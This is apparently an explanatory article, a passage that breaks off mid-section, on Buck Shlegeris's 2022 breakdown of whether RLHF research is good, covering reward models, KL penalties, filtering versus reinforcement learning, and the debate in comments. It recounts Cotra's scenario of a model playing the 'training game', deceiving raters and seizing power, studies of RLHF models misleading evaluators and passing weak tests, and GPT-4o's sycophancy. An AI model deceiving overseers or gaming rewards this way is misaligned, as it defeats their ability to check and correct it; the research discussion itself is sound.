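# Was RLHF research good? Buck Shlegeris's separation of the questions

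## What did Shlegeris ask about RLHF, and why separately?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. It suits tasks where good work is easier to recognise than to define, such as writing a helpful answer or a fair summary. Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between clips of play to train agents on Atari games in 2017. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. It reached the general public at the end of 2022 with ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2022) said it had trained using RLHF.

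Some of the people who developed RLHF were working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems, including ones that may become more capable than people, to do what their makers or users intend. OpenAI's alignment team developed InstructGPT, and ChatGPT used the same methods with small changes. Within a year of InstructGPT's release, the team's technique had helped turn language models into a consumer product, and people who worried about the risks of AI disagreed about how to judge that.

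On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Buck Shlegeris (2022) posted *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. He worked at Redwood Research, an independent alignment research organisation, and the podcast Clearer Thinking (2022) had introduced him that June as Redwood's chief technology officer. He is now its chief executive. According to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*, he began empirical alignment work there in mid-2021, after a period at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

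Shlegeris thought that people arguing about RLHF were answering several different questions, and slipping from one to another without noticing. Some called RLHF "a promising alignment strategy". Others said that it "won't work", or that it "is just capabilities research", meaning that it makes AI more powerful without making it safer. So he wrote out ten questions and one objection, and gave his opinion on each.

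### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with a pretrained model, a language model trained so far only to predict text, most of it from the web. Such a model has learned a lot but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert points out that if it is given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because one quiz question often follows another.

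Next, supervised fine-tuning trains the pretrained model to imitate example answers, with no reward signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes hiring 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and later judged the model's own. The fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. After this stage, the model answers questions instead of continuing them.

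Then people compare outputs. One of Lambert's sample prompts comes from someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer tells the person to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests practising once, focusing on one or two main points, and resting. Neither is wrong, and it would be hard to write a rule that picks out the better one, but a rater only has to choose. Suppose she chooses the warmer answer.

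Her choice covers two answers to one prompt, and training needs a score for any answer to any prompt. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second language model, altered so that it outputs a single number. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

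Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The rater's choice above raises the warm answer's score relative to the blunt one's. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this step. Over many comparisons, the reward model learns to give higher scores for any features that chosen answers tend to have, including features nobody meant to reward. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive.

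Reinforcement learning is the last step. The language model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT's developers used 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all, so in this step the reward model stands in for the raters. Developers usually hold the process back with a penalty. Training then maximises

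average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities over possible answers have moved, and β sets how much that movement costs. Without some such restraint a model can end up with answers that score very well and are bad. Developers can also repeat the cycle, collecting fresh comparisons on the improved model's outputs.

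Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the pretrained GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Much of the quarrel over RLHF arises because this result can be described both as better alignment, since the model did more of what users asked, and as greater usefulness. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the training aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the labellers and the researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

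### Narrow and broad RLHF

The term "RLHF" also had two meanings. Narrow RLHF is the plan to build a powerful AI by training it on ratings from people who have no AI assistance. Broad RLHF is any fine-tuning of a pretrained model on an overseer's evaluations of what it does, where the overseer can be a person, a person helped by AI, or another model. One can predict whether narrow RLHF will succeed because it is a complete proposal, but broad RLHF is a family of methods that leaves most of the important choices open.

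Shlegeris wondered in passing whether he was using the term "RLHF" unreasonably broadly, but said he did not much care about the terminology. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reserve the term for methods that collect evaluations from humans, fit a reward model to them and optimise against it. They nonetheless ask for a closer look at how RLHF "as an alignment strategy" relates to RLHF "as an engineering tool", which is close to the distinction Shlegeris wanted. In the 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that now also includes reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. Those automatic rewards involve no overseer's judgement, so they fall outside even the broad sense of RLHF.

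Shlegeris compared broad RLHF to backpropagation, the calculation that works out how each of a neural network's parameters should change to reduce its error. Practically all modern AI training relies on backpropagation. Any workable plan for aligning a powerful AI will probably use it, but nobody would call it an alignment plan, because every reckless plan uses it too. Similarly, Shlegeris expected good plans to contain RLHF, but thought that a developer who wanted AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) as fast as possible, and did not care whether it was aligned, would plausibly want RLHF as well. If both developers would use RLHF, knowing that a plan includes it is of little help in judging the plan. One also has to know who the overseer is, what help the overseer has, and what else the plan contains.

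### Side effects, and what would have happened anyway

The charge that RLHF is "just capabilities research" depends partly on the idea of a capabilities externality, the side effect by which safety research makes AI more powerful or more profitable. Hendrycks and Mazeika had used the term in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), six months before Shlegeris wrote. They imagine a researcher trying to improve some measure of safety. She can improve only that measure, or she can improve it by making the model more intelligent in general, in which case the net effect on safety is unclear. One of their examples was reinforcement learning on user preferences, because "users prefer smarter models".

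They advised safety researchers to measure both effects and show that they had improved the balance, but did not hold that capabilities are bad in themselves. By that standard, InstructGPT's results are mixed. Ouyang and colleagues report that RLHF made the model somewhat worse on several public tests of language ability, though mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training greatly reduced the loss. But a model can sell better without scoring better on such tests, and the harm Shlegeris considered comes from sales: easier commercialisation attracts investment, which brings AGI sooner and leaves researchers less time to work on alignment first. The definition therefore has to include profit as well as power.

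Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if these people had not done this work. Suppose a safety team publishes a method that lets companies build much better products, and a commercial team would have found the same method eight months later. The externality is large, but the counterfactual impact on the products is that they arrive eight months earlier. So RLHF could have made AI far more useful even if safety researchers changed little by working on it. How much they changed is a historical question that can't be answered by studying how RLHF works.

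### The eleven items

Shlegeris's questions are of four kinds: whether RLHF is sufficient, whether it is safer than the alternatives, what past research on it did, and what researchers should do next. The table groups them by kind and shortens their wording.

| Kind | Question or objection | Shlegeris's short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Is narrow RLHF a promising way to build an aligned AGI? | No. It amounts to hardly trying, and would probably (not certainly) go badly. |
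| Sufficiency | Could broad RLHF be part of a plan that has some hope? | Yes, very likely, as a component. |
| Sufficiency | Isn't broad RLHF frightening, since it selects for models that look aligned? | Yes, but he knows of no compelling alternative that could compete. |
| Sufficiency | Would an improved RLHF, for instance one that needs fewer ratings, be a solid plan? | Surely not, though the improvement might remove a bottleneck. |
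| Alternatives | Is RLHF more dangerous than prompting, or than filtering (generating many outputs and keeping the one rated highest)? | It does not seem worse, and is reasonably likely to be safer than prompting. |
| Past research | Did the first papers applying RLHF to deep neural networks have any value? | Some. They gave the techniques longer to mature. |
| Past research | Has RLHF work done massive net harm by making AI easier to sell? | He is not sure. A notable speed-up is quite plausible, and probably bad. |
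| Past research | Objection: RLHF makes it easier to train models that only look aligned, which makes agreement about the danger harder to reach. | Such models will fool some people. But a little RLHF is enough to make them, so a boycott by safety researchers would have changed little. |
| Next research | Is it ever worth experimenting on training schemes that are not complete solutions? | Yes. |
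| Next research | Should researchers work on improving RLHF itself now? | It probably helps alignment and may boost capabilities. He would not normally recommend or fund it, and prefers that people do it privately. |
| Next research | Should researchers study schemes that use RLHF as a building block? | Yes. He expects a large share of the best alignment research to look like this. |

Two researchers could accept every answer in the right-hand column and still argue about whether RLHF is good. The first says no, because she is thinking of a company that trains a very powerful model on the ratings of unaided contractors. The second says yes, because he is choosing a research project and thinking of schemes in which AI helps people judge AI. She points out that raters can be fooled, and he points out that it is hard to think of an alignment scheme that uses no feedback. Neither persuades the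 other, because each already believes what the other is saying. No experiment could settle the argument, but they could end it quickly by asking what RLHF is supposed to be good for.

A more practical reason to keep the questions apart is that they call for different evidence. Whether unaided raters can supervise a powerful AI depends on what raters can detect and how models behave under training. Whether the early papers hastened AGI depends on what other laboratories were doing at the time. Answering one question also doesn't settle the others. Someone might conclude that publishing the early work was a mistake but that safety researchers should now study schemes built on RLHF, since the method is public and every large laboratory can use it regardless of what those researchers do.

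Separating the questions does not settle them. Two people may agree that RLHF research gave safety work a more mature tool and also brought AGI somewhat closer, and still disagree about which effect matters more, however carefully they word the questions.

Shlegeris said that he wrote the post "kind of quickly", did not have time to justify every claim, and might regret publishing it instead of waiting to write something better. He gives specific reasons for expecting narrow RLHF to fail, a view he believed many RLHF researchers already shared. His endorsement of research that uses RLHF as a building block is more relevant to what a safety researcher should do, but it is only one sentence long, and he gives no separate argument for it.

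## Can RLHF align a powerful AI, alone or as part of a larger plan?

Shlegeris sorted his doubts about narrow RLHF into oversight problems, which come from the limits of the human raters, and a catastrophe problem, which would remain even if the raters never made a mistake.

A contractor might have to compare two programs that a model has written to process a bank's payments. If she and her colleagues can't tell which is better, they pick more or less at random. Their choices split evenly, so the reward model gives both programs the same score and training doesn't favour the better one. The main loss in this case is usefulness, because people have no way to train the AI to do complicated work well.

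It is worse if the raters prefer the wrong program. For example, 70% of them might choose a program that is tidy and full of reassuring comments but has a flaw none of them can find. The formula that links scores to choices then puts the flawed program about 0.85 points ahead, and reinforcement learning makes programs like it more likely. More ratings won't help, because they only measure the shared mistake more precisely. Shlegeris argued that when the overseer is wrong in this way, the feedback actively selects for an AI that deceives people.

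The catastrophe problem arises because ratings apply only to what a model has done so far. A model that behaves well because it is waiting for a chance to seize power can produce the same outputs as an honest one. Even a perfect overseer would then give both the same ratings, and Shlegeris thought the waiting model would probably succeed when its chance came.

He doubted that many alignment researchers were seriously proposing narrow RLHF, since OpenAI's alignment plan already stressed using models to help people evaluate other models.

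### The training game

For the basic case for pessimism, Shlegeris pointed to Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), published five months earlier. Cotra imagined a company called Magma training a model called Alex. She made three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, human feedback on a wide range of tasks is enough to produce a model that can do scientific research by itself, and companies take only basic precautions against an AI takeover. She assumed the racing and the minimal precautions to make the argument clear, not because she expected them. If all three assumptions hold, she thought a takeover more likely than not.

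Alex is trained in the same stages as InstructGPT, but on a much wider range of tasks, from maths puzzles to business advice. By the end, Alex can do machine learning research, and human raters have scored its work for much of its training. Cotra therefore expects it to have what she calls situational awareness, meaning that it knows that it is a model in training, how its rewards are determined, and what mistakes its raters make.

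Knowing the raters' mistakes helps a model get more reward. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a model, Alex, in the 1400s. If Alex works out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it will get more reward for hiding this than for saying it. Modern developers presumably have mistaken convictions too, and like other people they respond to charm and underrate rare disasters. Where raters make such errors, a model that does whatever gets rewarded outscores one that does what they intend. Cotra calls the first strategy "playing the training game". A model playing it looks as safe and helpful as it can, but knowingly goes against people's intentions wherever that gets more reward.

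She expects simple safety measures to change how Alex plays the training game, but not to stop Alex from playing it. If Magma hires more careful raters, Alex is still rewarded for the deceptions they miss. If Magma tests Alex with tempting situations, Alex is rewarded for working out which situations are tests. Honesty earns as much reward as playing the training game only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realise that deception would earn more. Even then, the rewards are only equal, so they give no reason to expect honesty.

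In the laboratory this does limited harm, like employees telling the boss what she wants to hear. The danger comes when Magma deploys many copies of Alex and they do research faster than people can follow. Raters can then judge only crude results, such as whether profits are rising, and taking control of the rewards earns more reward than pleasing the raters. A model that cared about something other than reward would also have a motive to take control, which would give it the freedom and resources to pursue its aim. If Magma catches and punishes a failed attempt, Alex may just learn to be more patient.

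The argument depends heavily on whether training finds the strategy that earns the most reward. Some people had suggested to Cotra that honesty might be a simpler or more natural strategy, and that training might produce it even if it earned slightly less reward. She found their arguments unconvincing and thought it dangerous to rely on them. Nobody could test her judgement about how training would turn out in 2022, because nobody had a model like Alex.

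Jan Brauner, a co-author of *How to catch an AI liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), commented on Shlegeris's post as JanB that he found the usual presentation of these problems confusing. He agreed that the oversight problems are specific to RLHF. Scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, is an attempt to solve them. But the catastrophe problem can appear with any reinforcement learning that rewards only outputs, which includes most scalable oversight. In recursive reward modelling, for example, people use AI systems they have already trained to help them evaluate the next one. To establish that RLHF is more likely than this to end in disaster, someone would have to show either that fooling raters leads to disaster or that RLHF is especially likely to produce a model that waits for a chance to do harm. Brauner said that people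 very rarely argue for either.

Cotra's essay links raters' mistakes to catastrophe. It argues that each time a mistake rewards deception, training favours a general strategy of acting against the raters when that is advantageous, which the model carries into deployment. If she is right, better oversight reduces the risk of catastrophe but does not remove it. But her argument depends on small deceptions in training growing into something much larger in deployment, and a habit of telling raters what they like to hear might only lead to more flattery.

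### RLHF with better overseers

The plan Shlegeris favoured still trains a model on feedback, but AI and other software help the human overseers give that feedback, and a red team supplies some of the inputs. The red team's job is to find situations in which the model behaves very badly.

Help for the overseers addresses the oversight problems. For example, a second model might point out suspicious lines in the payment program, so that the contractor sees the flaw before she chooses. The red team's inputs address the catastrophe problem. If a model is waiting for an opportunity, developers can stage one while they can still correct the model. Cotra's reply about tests applies here too, because this works only if the model can't reliably tell a staged opportunity from a real one.

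Shlegeris accepted the worry that such a plan selects for models that look aligned, but he knew of no compelling alternative, because training a model on a reward signal "is basically all of machine learning".

David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher who writes as davidad, objected that Shlegeris had changed the subject in this answer. Critics worry about human feedback, but Shlegeris had asked about an overseer's feedback and then answered about reward signals of any kind. Not all machine learning trains models to please a judge. Pretraining also minimises an error, but the model only learns to predict the next piece of text and gets no reward for steering a long series of actions towards some result.

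Dalrymple wanted some separation between what a model learns to maximise and the human judgement of whether the result looks good. People who build financial models do something similar when they hold back some historical data for testing, because a model can fit its training data and still be useless. He suggested training an AI to achieve formally specified goals inside a predictive simulation of the world. People would look at the simulated results and, if they disliked them, write better goals. The AI would never be rewarded for their approval, so training would not push it to make their evaluations wrong.

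Robert Kirk, another commenter, doubted that this was a method of alignment. He argued that it is not much use unless the formal goals include most of what people care about, and writing all of that down formally is a large part of the original problem. He added that some pressure to look good would remain, because people would keep searching for goals whose results they liked. The extra distance might also make it harder to get the AI to do what people actually want.

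Shlegeris conceded that he had conflated overseer feedback with reward signals in general, and said it was reasonable to ask him to justify doing so. He did not think this changed the situation much, and he believed that some people did have the worry he had answered. Dalrymple said he was not trying to show in that discussion that his approach was practical or competitive. He had therefore shown that an alternative could be described, but Shlegeris's claim was that no alternative looked good enough to rely on.

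Roger Dearnaley later made a less ambitious proposal to rate the pretraining text, or samples written by people or a weaker model, instead of the strong model's own outputs. A very persuasive model then cannot win over its raters during training. As Dearnaley noted, though, fewer of the ratings cover things the strong model is likely to do, so developers would probably need more of them.

### Improving RLHF or building on it

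Brauner asked why Shlegeris favoured research that builds on RLHF over research that only improves it, for example by getting the same result from fewer ratings.

If training needs fewer ratings, oversight can improve a good deal. A million ratings at one minute each take nearly 17,000 hours. If training needed only 5,000, raters could spend over three hours on each in the same total time, and developers could give the work to experts. Brauner expected this to help at least as much as using hurried lay judges in several rounds of a scheme such as debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge. Shlegeris had written that a developer who needed only thousands of labels from a highly skilled team would be much better off than one who needed millions.

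Brauner also pointed out that research that builds on RLHF makes AI more capable. In late 2022 he guessed that Google was holding back its language models because they sometimes produced offensive text. Training on adversarial inputs, which Shlegeris favoured, might fix that problem better than making ratings more efficient would. So both kinds of research help alignment and make AI easier to sell.

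One defense of Shlegeris's preference is that expert ratings won't always be enough. Three hours of an expert's time are valuable as long as the expert can tell good work from bad in that time. Once models do work that no unaided expert can judge, using expert ratings more efficiently won't help, and experts will need some form of assistance. That is a reason to start on assistance early, but it doesn't show that efficiency research is a poor use of time until then. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) wrote that he thought it was hard to make progress on the more difficult problems before implementing basic solutions, which suggests that the two kinds of work are less separate than Shlegeris's recommendation implies.

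Dalrymple complained that Shlegeris argued in detail only for relatively uncontroversial points, and not for the value of building on RLHF, which is probably what people mean when they ask whether RLHF is promising. He feared that readers would find the recommendation more convincing than they should.

Shlegeris replied that he had not intended this, that people really do confuse the questions, and that some of his other answers were controversial too. This addresses any suspicion of a rhetorical trick but adds no argument for the research. The rest of his post supports a modest case that somebody should find out how to help overseers, because competitive plans will probably train on an overseer's feedback and unaided overseers will not be good enough. That argument makes the research necessary for such plans to work, but does not show that it is likely to succeed or deserves a large share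 of the field's effort.

### What happened when people trained models this way

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether raters' mistakes teach a model to mislead them. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one version of it with a reward model built for the task and another with a reward model built from general human preferences. To imitate a hurried human check, they rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests.

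They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to check each program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. After RLHF, correctness barely improved, but the evaluators' approval rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
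|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

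*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found a simpler explanation for much of this in the code. The reward models scored answers about a story without receiving the story. The model that wrote the answers received only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore hardly teach it to answer correctly, and mainly taught it to sound convincing.

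They repeated the training with the general reward model, but used the full stories and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, accuracy remained close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. However, they repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

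Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They stood by their claim. They said that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that they themselves had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The results of both groups fit what Shlegeris said about overseers. Training improves the answers when the source of the reward can tell whether they are right, and otherwise improves persuasion. The original experiment can't show how often ordinary RLHF relies on a reward source that can't judge the answers.

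A commercial example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

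The checks before release looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. Users in a small trial liked the new model, and OpenAI went ahead on the strength of their response, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company had changed several things at once, so this is weaker evidence about cause than an experiment would be, and clicks from users are not the same as ratings from trained staff. But OpenAI did use approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked, which is close to what Dalrymple had warned about. It could correct the mistake within days because flattery is easy to notice once many people are using a model, whereas a hidden flaw in a payment program might take much longer to find.

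Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Some alignment researchers have become more hopeful because certain models, notably Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, have acted as if they cared about people even in situations far from their training. This is some evidence against the expectation that good behaviour would vanish as soon as the setting changed. Others reply that they always expected RLHF to appear to work for years, while people could still supervise the results. In Cotra's story, too, Alex passes every safety test that Magma sets. Good behaviour in today's models is therefore weak evidence about models that people can no longer check.

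### Automated rewards

Shlegeris did not consider narrow RLHF the worst plan he had heard. He thought it might be worse to train a model on automated rewards, such as rewards for solving a series of maths problems, and hope that it turned out aligned. A model rewarded only for correct proofs gets no training in honesty or in doing what people ask. But he found it quite plausible that the resulting faults would be so obvious that developers would quickly go back to human feedback.

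Developers adopted automated rewards on a large scale but combined them with human feedback. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, largely on maths, coding and similar problems whose answers a program could check. It also used reward models based on human preferences to make R1 helpful and harmless. In 2025, OpenAI described a similar mixture for ChatGPT, with rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules and popular with users. Shlegeris was right that developers would not rely on automated rewards alone, but they kept using human feedback throughout rather than returning to it.

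Cotra had allowed for such a mixture. Alex gets some of its rewards from game scores and from software that finds bugs, and her argument requires only that a model can increase some of its rewards by going against what people want. An automatic check removes the rater's mistakes about whether a sum is right, but it can still miss things that matter. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came from two easy tests, and the model learned to write incorrect code that passed simple tests.

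## Is RLHF more dangerous than prompting or filtering a model?

A developer can get useful work out of a pretrained model without RLHF. One way is to write a prompt that makes a useful answer the likely continuation, for instance by setting the question in a page of expert replies. Another is filtering, also known as best-of-n, which means generating, say, 100 answers from the unchanged model and keeping the highest-rated one.

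Shlegeris did not think RLHF was more dangerous than prompting or filtering, and he thought it was reasonably likely to be safer than prompting. He wrote that many LessWrong commenters disagreed with him, but that he had not heard a compelling argument from them.

### Getting the same work from a weaker model

He preferred RLHF to prompting because it probably draws out more of what a model can do, so a developer who needs a particular level of performance can get it from a less capable model. A commenter called Dalcy replied that this didn't follow, and asked why drawing out more capability should make anyone safer.

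Another commenter gave a numerical example. Suppose a pretrained model performs at 50 on some task, but has the potential to reach 100 if someone brings out all of its ability, and the developer needs 70. RLHF adds 40%, which is just enough, while prompting adds 20% and only gets to 60. A developer who relies on prompting therefore needs a model that starts at 58.3, and if its potential is again twice its starting level, that model could reach 116.7. Suppose also that models become able to deceive their makers and seize power once their potential passes 105. The developer can then reach 70 with a model below that threshold by using RLHF, but needs one above it to get there by prompting. Potential matters because a model that turned against people might use all of its ability, including the part that no prompt had brought out.

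Dalrymple listed the premises, several of which he doubted. He treated performance as a single quantity. At some level of performance, an AI can help people end the period in which somebody might still build a catastrophic AI. At a higher level, a model that has been waiting for its chance can seize power, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. He also assumed that each method converts a fixed share of a model's performance into aligned performance, and that the best available models improve fairly gradually.

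In the commenter's example, the shares are 70% for RLHF and 60% for prompting, so RLHF is useful and safe while potential is between 100 and 105. If the next generation of models jumps from 95 to 110, developers skip that range and RLHF gives them no advantage. Dalrymple thought the argument was valid, but he doubted that treachery needs more ability than helping does, that the share is fixed, and that progress is gradual enough.

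Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, showed that the argument needs fewer assumptions. He separated a model's performance at the wanted task from its performance at a treacherous turn, so it no longer matters which of the two requires more ability. He also compared RLHF and prompting on the same model, so the argument no longer assumes gradual progress. The two remaining premises are that RLHF brings out more of the wanted performance than prompting does, and that it brings out no more of the ability to carry out a treacherous turn.

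Shah noted that these are plausible only as averages, and that his proof does not work for averages. For example, suppose a treacherous turn requires a performance of 65. Prompting always yields 60, while RLHF yields 50 or 70 with equal probability. Both average 60, but RLHF produces a dangerous model half the time. He still considered the argument strong unless someone had a reason to disbelieve it.

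Critics of RLHF thought it was more dangerous than the alternatives. Shah took his premise about treacherous turns from Shlegeris's other claim, that RLHF is no worse than the alternatives. The elicitation argument relies on that claim, so it can't also be used to support it.

It is also unclear how far reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already has. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* points out that pretrained models trained with reinforcement learning on some maths problems learn to reason at length, and then score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests. This is good evidence that such training is powerful, though it comes from maths problems, not human ratings. But if training adds ability, the model's potential does not stay at 100, and a model that starts out weaker need not end up weaker.

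### Does training break the link between ratings and quality?

Dalrymple's own argument against RLHF applies Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy for a goal to stop tracking that goal when someone optimises the proxy hard. Raters make errors, and they tend to prefer an impressive fabrication that looks well reasoned to "I don't know". In ordinary text, the features that impress raters often accompany real quality, such as consistency with other information, and a model picks up some of that connection by learning to predict text. Reinforcement learning then breaks the connection by rewarding the model for whatever raises its ratings, including ways of looking well reasoned without being so. Filtering only chooses among answers from the unchanged model, where the connection still holds, so an answer that looks well reasoned is more likely to be well reasoned.

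Erik Jenner gave an example in which each answer has a rating and a true quality. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Picking the highest-rated of 1,000 answers then gives an average rating of about 3.24 and an average quality of half that, 1.62. A developer could instead change the model until a typical answer has a rating of 3.24. If the change moves only the ratings, average quality stays at 0. Jenner imagined a model with partly separate mechanisms for producing truth and for producing high ratings, where RLHF might strengthen only the second. Another commenter guessed that RLHF would strengthen both, and the ratings mechanism only slightly more.

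Jenner had doubts about filtering too. If people filtered hard enough to match the ratings of a fine-tuned model, they might also end up with answers that only look good. Perhaps filtering seems safe just because it takes too many samples to do much of it. In the bell-curve example, an average rating of 6 would take more than 500 million samples for each answer. Dalrymple replied that some answers are both as convincing and as useful as possible, so a highly rated answer can still be useful. Jenner was not sure, since the answers that people find easiest to approve might be simple and false.

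### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

Shlegeris accepted that raters make systematic errors and that pretraining preserves some useful correlations. He was unsure about the rest. His reply relied on the KL penalty, the charge for drifting from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out which model would do best under the reward and the penalty together:

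π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here x is a possible output, π₀(x) is its probability under the starting model, and π\*(x) is its probability under the best possible model. The reward for the output is r(x), β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If one output scores β points more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7.

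The proof is that average reward minus the penalty equals a constant, β log Z, minus β times the KL divergence of the trained model from π\*, so the total is greatest when that divergence is zero. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole sequences of states, the form that applies to agents.

RLHF doesn't change the relative odds of two answers with the same reward, so among answers with any given rating, the share of good ones is the same as before training. On this account RLHF, like filtering, changes how often each answer appears but not how rating relates to quality. In Jenner's example, RLHF with a β of about 0.31 moves the average rating to 3.24 and the average quality to 1.62, exactly as filtering does.

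| Change to the model's answers | Average rating | Average quality | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.9 |
| Move the ratings alone | 3.24 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Reweight with the formula | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Moving only the ratings earns the same reward as reweighting but takes the model further from its starting point, so a penalty on that distance discourages it. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best model would produce only its highest-scoring output, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

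Dalrymple had thought that InstructGPT's only penalty was on each small training step. He said that learning of a second penalty made him feel slightly better about RLHF, "but not much". If β, the weight on that second penalty, is tiny, it gives no protection, and if it is enormous, the model ignores the feedback. LawrenceC, another commenter, replied that anyone who filters faces the same choice when setting the threshold.

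Shlegeris was not fully satisfied with his reply, because he wanted an argument that did not rely on the penalty. He did not consider the two methods identical, but he argued that nobody can tell which has the worse Goodhart problem without further assumptions about how ratings relate to true value, so there is no particular reason to suspect reinforcement learning of being worse.

### One badly mistaken rating

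LawrenceC gave an example where those assumptions matter a lot. A million ordinary sentences are all equally likely, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100. There is also one faulty sentence, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. A filter that accepts only scores above 99 lets through about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the faulty one, so it picks the faulty one about once in 10,000 times.

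The formula does much worse. To limit the faulty sentence to half of all outputs, β must be about 7,200. The best ordinary sentence is then only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training has achieved almost nothing. If the developer halves β to get more benefit, the faulty sentence makes up all but about one in a million outputs.

Filtering does better because it doesn't use the size of the error. Keeping the best of n samples can make any one output at most n times as likely as before, however inflated its score. The formula instead multiplies the output's odds by an amount that grows exponentially with the score. With a million samples, though, filtering would still pick the faulty sentence about 63% of the time.

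LawrenceC mentioned capping the rewards as a remedy. If nothing can score above 100, a developer can set β to 1. The ordinary sentences then average about 99, and the faulty one appears about once in 10,000 times, the same as with the filter. So the danger in this case comes from trusting extreme scores, which a developer can avoid without giving up reinforcement learning. But a cap does not help if the reward model gives normal scores to many bad answers.

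### What happens in training

The formula describes the best possible model, but training may not find it. Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, invented an example of a model with three parts. One produces text that is true and persuasive, another affects only truth, and the third affects only persuasiveness. Training can change how much weight each part gets, but the weights must add up to 1. If the third part is the most persuasive, reinforcement learning that rewards persuasiveness gives it all the weight, and truth falls to zero. Filtering the original model's outputs for persuasiveness would have raised truth too.

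Christiano replied that this happens because the invented model can't produce the distribution in the formula. The model's limits force it to trade off truth against persuasion, while filtering gets around those limits by generating many samples. Marks himself put little weight on the example, partly because it shows no harm from hard filtering, whereas real experiments do.

The most relevant experiment had appeared two months before Shlegeris's post. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a model pursues an imperfect reward. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion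 parameters, on those labels. They optimised language models against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or by filtering up to 60,000 samples, and tracked the gold score.

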